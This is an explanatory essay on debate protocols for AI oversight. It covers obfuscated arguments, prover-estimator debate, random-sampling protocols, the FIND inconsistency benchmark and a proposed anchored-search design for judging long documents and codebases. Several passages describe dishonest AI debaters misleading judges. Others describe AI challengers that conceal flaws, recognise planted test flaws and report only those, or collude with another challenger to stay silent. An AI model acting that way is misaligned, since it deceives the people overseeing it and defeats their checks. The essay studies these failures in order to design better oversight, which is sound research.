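Suppose a novel has 1,000 passages and one conflicting pair. A judge who samples passages at random has to read almost the whole novel for a 95% chance of finding both. If a challenger names the pair, the judge reads only those two passages, however long the novel is. The challenger still has to search the whole novel, but it is a language model and reads much faster than a person.

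In their paper on how much a judge has to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that nomination is close to the best possible method. If the right verdict depends on all n bits of an input, a debate can settle it only if the judge reads at least log₂ n bits. Identifying one of the novel's 499,500 pairs takes 19 bits, so a judge can't do much better than read where the flaw is and check it. They also find that letting the judge make random choices helps little or not at all.

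These results assume all-powerful debaters. A challenger who always finds the flaw makes random sampling unnecessary, but a real challenger may miss the flaw, or know that one exists without being able to find it.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can use an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a few wrong steps that neither debater can locate. Both may know that the conclusion is false, but the challenger can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

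Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and a debater has no practical way to find them. A dishonest defender claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The challenger knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. If the challenger guesses, the defender splits that range again, and the debate almost always ends at a small range that contains no factor.

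An honest debater can defend the quick test with a proof that it works, but the dishonest opponent can insist that some step of the proof is wrong without saying which. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a debate. The honest side could argue that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, so the opponent's failure to name one suggests there is none. The same reasoning doesn't help the dishonest side, because factors are hard to find. But for the physics questions in their experiments, such as one about a ball on a string, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments that looked no different from honest ones.

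The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

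Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search through it would find a flaw if its conclusion were wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong.

In a codebase, a challenger can sometimes prove that a flaw exists without locating it. If a payroll program pays someone the wrong amount, the challenger can show the judge the failed run and leave the defender to work out which two functions disagree. A story can't be run, so a challenger who only suspects a contradiction has no such evidence to show the judge.

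### Estimating instead of naming

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the challenger to name the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version of this protocol, which first appeared in 2025. The defender, called the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the challenger, called the estimator, only states how likely each is to be true.

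The defender then picks a sub-claim and says whether the challenger's probability for it is too high or too low. It splits this sub-claim in turn, and the two continue until they reach a question the judge can answer. If the defender named the right direction, it earns a reward that depends on how far the challenger's probability was from the judge's answer. Similar rewards in earlier rounds give the challenger a reason to keep its probabilities consistent.

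Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The challenger gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one the defender picks is probably true, in which case the challenger's estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The defender therefore gains almost nothing from hiding a flaw it can't locate.

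However, a challenger can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose a claim depends on 100 true sub-claims, and the challenger gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the sub-claims are independent, this implies only a 37% chance that they are all true. The overall estimate is far too low, but the defender can't find any single estimate that is wrong by more than one percentage point.

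An honest defender is therefore sure to do well only with a *stable* argument. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion of a stable argument changes with probability at most

ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fairly small number. A defender with an unstable argument tends to lose even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. Their earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses each sub-claim's own probability, as in the formula above.

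The theorem is also not yet practical. It shows that the challenger does well on average over many questions, so a dishonest defender might still win on a particular one. It proves that a suitable challenger exists, but the procedure for constructing that challenger requires knowing the correct answers in advance. The bound on the challenger's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10³⁶ for a 40-chapter novel with one sub-claim per chapter.

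### Drawing a sub-claim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The defender again splits a claim into sub-claims, but also states which of them are true. Both sides have agreed on a rule for combining these answers, such as a majority vote. The challenger can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual sub-claims, and wins at once if this is correct. Otherwise, the challenger draws one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with it.

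Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 papers are correct and support it. The defender says that 66 papers, or two thirds, are correct and support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 are and do, so at least 17 of the 66 fail. Checking one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of catching the defender. Eleven such checks raise the chance to about 96%.

If the defender instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper overturns the majority. A random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the challenger has to check all 50 to be sure.

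Li and colleagues measure this delicacy with *fractional block sensitivity*. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and every set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights that meets this condition.

With 66 supporting papers, any set that overturns the majority contains at least 17 of them. A weight of 1/17 for each is enough, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one can overturn the majority alone and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. If the challenger draws sub-claims in proportion to their weights, each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of selecting a false one. The definition of stability uses the same ρ.

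The debate may need several rounds of splitting before it reaches something the judge can decide. With d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least

1/ρᵈ.

For three rounds and ρ = 4, this is 1/64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance. If each round splits a claim into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol protects the judge on every individual question if the debate runs enough times. Each side's best strategy is also to play honestly, whatever the other does. The challenger only has to know how strongly the conclusion depends on each sub-claim, not where the flaw is.

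Li and colleagues prove that, for this class of problems, no other protocol can need far fewer checks if the only way to learn a person's judgement is to ask. A challenger that predicts such judgements well might escape this limit, but the theorem gives no method for that.

### Claims that no two parts conflict

Li and colleagues don't discuss contradictions in long texts, so this example extends their definitions beyond the paper. Suppose a defender claims that a 40-chapter novel contains no contradictions and offers 40 sub-claims, one for each chapter: "This chapter doesn't contradict itself." All 40 can be true even if chapter 20 contradicts chapter 2. If the judge accepts this way of splitting the claim, the challenger can check every chapter without finding a false sub-claim.

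The protocol forbids such a split because the correct answers to the sub-claims must settle the original claim. A defender who proposes one should lose immediately. But the judge or the challenger has to notice that the chapters don't settle the claim, which may be harder in a technical argument than in this example.

The defender could instead offer a sub-claim for every pair of chapters. These would settle the narrower claim that no two chapters conflict, but they wouldn't rule out a contradiction among three. One conflict is enough to make the claim false, so each pair needs a weight of 1. Since 40 chapters form 780 pairs, the sensitivity is 780. If the protocol's limit is 10, the defender loses even if the novel has no conflicts.

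Splitting the claim in stages doesn't solve the problem. For example, a table could have a row and a column for each of 1,024 passages, with each cell representing a comparison of two passages. The defender claims that no cell contains a conflict, and splits the table into quarters. This has a sensitivity of only 4, but it takes ten rounds to reach a single cell. Since each flawed pair appears in two cells, one debate has only a 1 in 524,288 chance of reaching a given flawed pair, which is about the same as the chance of drawing it at random from the 523,776 possible pairs.

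A claim that *few* pairs conflict is less sensitive to any one pair. Suppose the defender claims that fewer than 5% of the 780 pairs of chapters conflict, and states that none do. At least 39 pairs must conflict to make the main claim false, so each pair needs a weight of only 1/39. The sensitivity is 780/39 = 20, and checking 59 random pairs gives a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

But in a novel with 1,000 passages, the 5% claim would still be true if almost 25,000 pairs conflicted. The novel of that length in the plot-hole example had only 90 conflicting pairs. To rule out 90 or more, the defender would need a claim with a sensitivity of about 5,550, which again means drawing roughly 17,000 pairs.

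Claims about single passages are easier to sample. Suppose the defender claims that fewer than 1% of the 1,000 passages conflict with anything else in the novel, and states that none do. This claim has a sensitivity of 100, so 299 random passages are enough. But the claim that one particular passage conflicts with none of the other 999 has a sensitivity of 999. A judge can therefore choose the first passage at random, but needs a good search or a challenger to find the one it conflicts with.

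### How many flaws real challengers find

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a benchmark from the company Kensho that measures how well language models can do a challenger's search. Financial experts planted an inconsistency in each of 375 test documents, including financial reports, economic analyses and non-fiction books. The median document is about 35,000 tokens, or 60 pages, long. A model has to list all the inconsistencies it finds, quote the conflicting passages and explain the problem.

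Showing a planted inconsistency often takes more than two pieces of text, and the average is five. In one school district's enrolment table, the total is 5,155, but the five numbers above it add up to 5,208. The judge needs all six numbers to see the mistake, so a debate should let the challenger name a small group as well as a pair.

GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies on average, ranging from 87% in US labour statistics reports to 43% in bond disclosures. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%, ranging from 92% in the labour reports to 60% in the bond disclosures.

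After controlling for the type of document and inconsistency, GPT-5 scored about 2.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10,000 tokens in a document. It also found only 54% of structural flaws, such as missing information or a reference to the wrong table, compared with 68% of numerical ones. These results are discouraging for debates about large codebases, which can be far longer than the documents in FIND.

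Errors that nobody planted seem harder to find. Lovering and colleagues collected 25 research papers, each with an inconsistency that its authors corrected in a later version. The models they tested found the known error in only 12. The best scores were between 7% and 11% on financial reports in which analysts had found errors, mostly in long tables.

GPT-5 also reported many previously unknown inconsistencies. Across 50 arXiv papers, the researchers judged 136 of its 196 suggestions legitimate, although none changed a paper's conclusions. A challenger can therefore be very useful to a judge looking for flaws, even if it is much less reliable at showing that there are none.

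### What a challenger's silence proves

How reassuring it is when a challenger finds nothing depends on how often it misses flaws. Suppose the probability that an artifact contains one flaw is p, and otherwise it has none. If the challenger finds a flaw with probability R and never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after it stays silent is

p(1 − R) / (1 − pR).

With even starting odds and R = 64%, this is 0.18/0.68, or about 26%. The table shows the same calculation for other results, also with even starting odds.

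| | Known flaws found | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, labour statistics reports | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, all types of document | 76% | 19% |
| GPT-5, all types of document | 64% | 26% |
| Research papers with a corrected error | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-5, bond disclosures | 43% | 36% |
| Financial reports with errors found by analysts | 11% | 47% |

A challenger's silence is much stronger evidence against many flaws than against one. If an artifact had ten flaws and the challenger had an independent 64% chance of finding each, it would miss all ten about once in 27,000 cases. But flaws in the same artifact may be hard to find for the same reason, so the chance of missing them all is probably higher.

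A second challenger helps less than one might expect, because models tend to miss the same flaws. Seven commercial models all missed the planted inconsistency in 78 of FIND's 375 documents. Given their individual scores, all seven would have missed it in about 11 documents if their misses had been independent within each document type. If a document is initially as likely to have a flaw as not, there is still a 17% chance of a flaw after all seven models find nothing, barely less than if only GPT-5.5 had checked and found nothing.

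The defender may miss the same flaws as the challenger, particularly if both are copies of one model. A model that misses a conflict between two functions while writing them may miss it again when reviewing them. FIND doesn't measure this, because people wrote the documents and planted the flaws. A judge might do better with a challenger from another developer, although models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed on the 78 documents.

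A challenger's silence is also weak evidence that an artifact is sound if the challenger has an incentive to conceal flaws. In a zero-sum debate, it loses by concealing a flaw. But if its goal of getting the artifact accepted outweighs its goal of winning, it can stay silent, and the judge can't distinguish this from an honest failure to find anything. Planting flaws in copies of the artifact and counting how many the challenger reports would expose a challenger that always conceals flaws, but not one that can recognise the planted flaws and reports only those.

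The penalty for false alarms matters too. Suppose the challenger gains one point if the judge accepts a nominated flaw and loses c points if the judge rejects it. Nominating a pair is then worthwhile only if the probability of winning is above

c / (1 + c).

The challenger needs to be more than 50% sure when c = 1 and more than 75% sure when c = 3. A high penalty spares the judge many bad nominations, but it makes silence less informative because the challenger may be withholding plausible suspicions.

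### False alarms and missing context

On FIND's own types of document, experts judged 52.5% of the flaws GPT-5 suggested beyond the planted ones to be genuine. A judge therefore has to read about two nominations for each real flaw, which is far less work than drawing thousands of random pairs. But a dishonest challenger could swamp the judge with false alarms, so it makes sense to limit nominations or penalize each one.

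Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that inconsistencies aren't always easy to verify, though they describe them as often "hard to find but easy to verify". The financial experts could answer yes, no or unsure to each suggestion, and they agreed on only 58.8% before discussing their decisions. Two of the researchers reviewed the suggestions on arXiv papers and agreed on 67.8%. Kensho notes that some suggestions concerned ambiguous information that might be inconsistent depending on outside context.

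As with the conflicting rules in the Model Spec, the defender needs a chance to point to context that resolves an apparent conflict. The challenger should then be able to respond, since that context may be misleading.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a code reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the calculation step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, which uses an external library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation doesn't match the version in the live system. The judge now only has to check which version is installed.

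An experiment with shorter tasks suggests that such exchanges may matter less than the original criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, with input either from the solver alone or from both the solver and an independent critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two.

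Removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect. But the judges in this experiment could see the whole problem and answer. In a debate about a large codebase, the judge hasn't read most of the code, so a rebuttal may contain a passage that the judge would otherwise never see.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two model pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often once there was a critic, summarising the criticism instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a judge should open both passages the challenger names and not just read the challenger's description of them.

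### Why nominated pairs can't give a rate

A challenger who shows the judge three contradictions has proved that there are at least three. If the rules allow only three nominations, a novel with three contradictions and one with 300 can lead to the same debate. The proportion of nominated pairs that are flawed can't be used to estimate the total either, because it measures how careful the challenger is.

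Even a full list of everything the challenger found gives only a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. The judge could divide the number of real flaws on the list by the challenger's recall, but recall depends on the document. If GPT-5 found 20 real flaws, the total would be about 23 at 87% recall and about 47 at 43% recall.

A judge also can't assume that a part of the document with few nominations has few flaws. About three quarters of the inconsistencies that GPT-5 reported in FIND's documents were mainly in the first half. The planted inconsistencies were also concentrated there, so this doesn't show how many later flaws GPT-5 overlooked.

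Comparing two challengers' findings doesn't give a reliable count of the flaws if both challengers have the same blind spots. Suppose a codebase has 100 flaws, 20 of which neither challenger can see. Each finds 60 of the other 80 at random, so they have about 45 in common. Biologists who catch, mark and release animals use this kind of overlap to estimate a population. Here the estimate would be 60 × 60/45 = 80, which leaves out the 20 flaws that neither challenger can see.

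### Random starting points and free nominations

A judge who wants both a rate and protection against a rare, serious flaw could combine anchored search with nomination:

1. The defender submits the artifact and can't change it afterwards.
2. The judge draws some units at random. For each of these anchors, the challenger searches the whole artifact and either names the units that conflict with it or reports that there are none.
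3. The challenger can also nominate a few conflicts anywhere in the artifact.
4. The defender can answer each nomination with context, and the challenger can respond before the judge decides.
5. To estimate the rate, the judge counts only conflicts that involve an anchor, and corrects for the challenger's recall.

In the novel with 1,000 passages and 90 contradictions, 180 passages conflict with another if no two contradictions share a passage. A sample of 60 anchors contains about 11 of them. A challenger with a recall of 64% finds about seven, so the estimated share of conflicting passages is

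7/60 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 18%.

The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 13 percentage points, not counting uncertainty about the recall. If half of the challenger's nominations are false alarms, the judge has to read about 14 nominated pairs.

Anchors are much less useful for finding a single fatal conflict. If the novel had only one flawed pair, the 60 anchors would include at least one of its two passages about 12% of the time, and the challenger would name the conflict about 7% of the time. With a free nomination, the same challenger would name it 64% of the time. A conflict found by free nomination shouldn't count toward the estimated rate unless one of its passages is also an anchor.

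The judge needs to know the challenger's recall for this task. FIND's 64% may be a poor guide, because searching for conflicts with one known passage is probably easier than searching a document for any inconsistency. The judge could plant conflicts in copies of the novel, include the altered passages among the anchors, and count how many the challenger reports. With 20 planted conflicts, the recall estimate would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

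Random anchors also make it harder for a challenger to withhold conflicts selectively, because it has to report on passages it didn't choose. A second challenger can search from the same anchors, and if it finds a conflict that the first denied, the judge has some evidence that the first is unreliable. This check is less helpful if both challengers have the same blind spots or have agreed to stay silent.

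Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. The Wikipedia study by Semnani and colleagues combined random anchors with a software search and human checks, but had no defender. Lovering and colleagues tested free nominations, also without a defender. Elasky and colleagues tested a critic on answers that the judge could see in full. None of these studies reports a test of the whole design. FIND's documents would not be ideal for such a test, because each has only one planted flaw, which most random anchors would miss. Long documents with many planted conflicts would be better, because researchers could compare the estimated rate with the true one.
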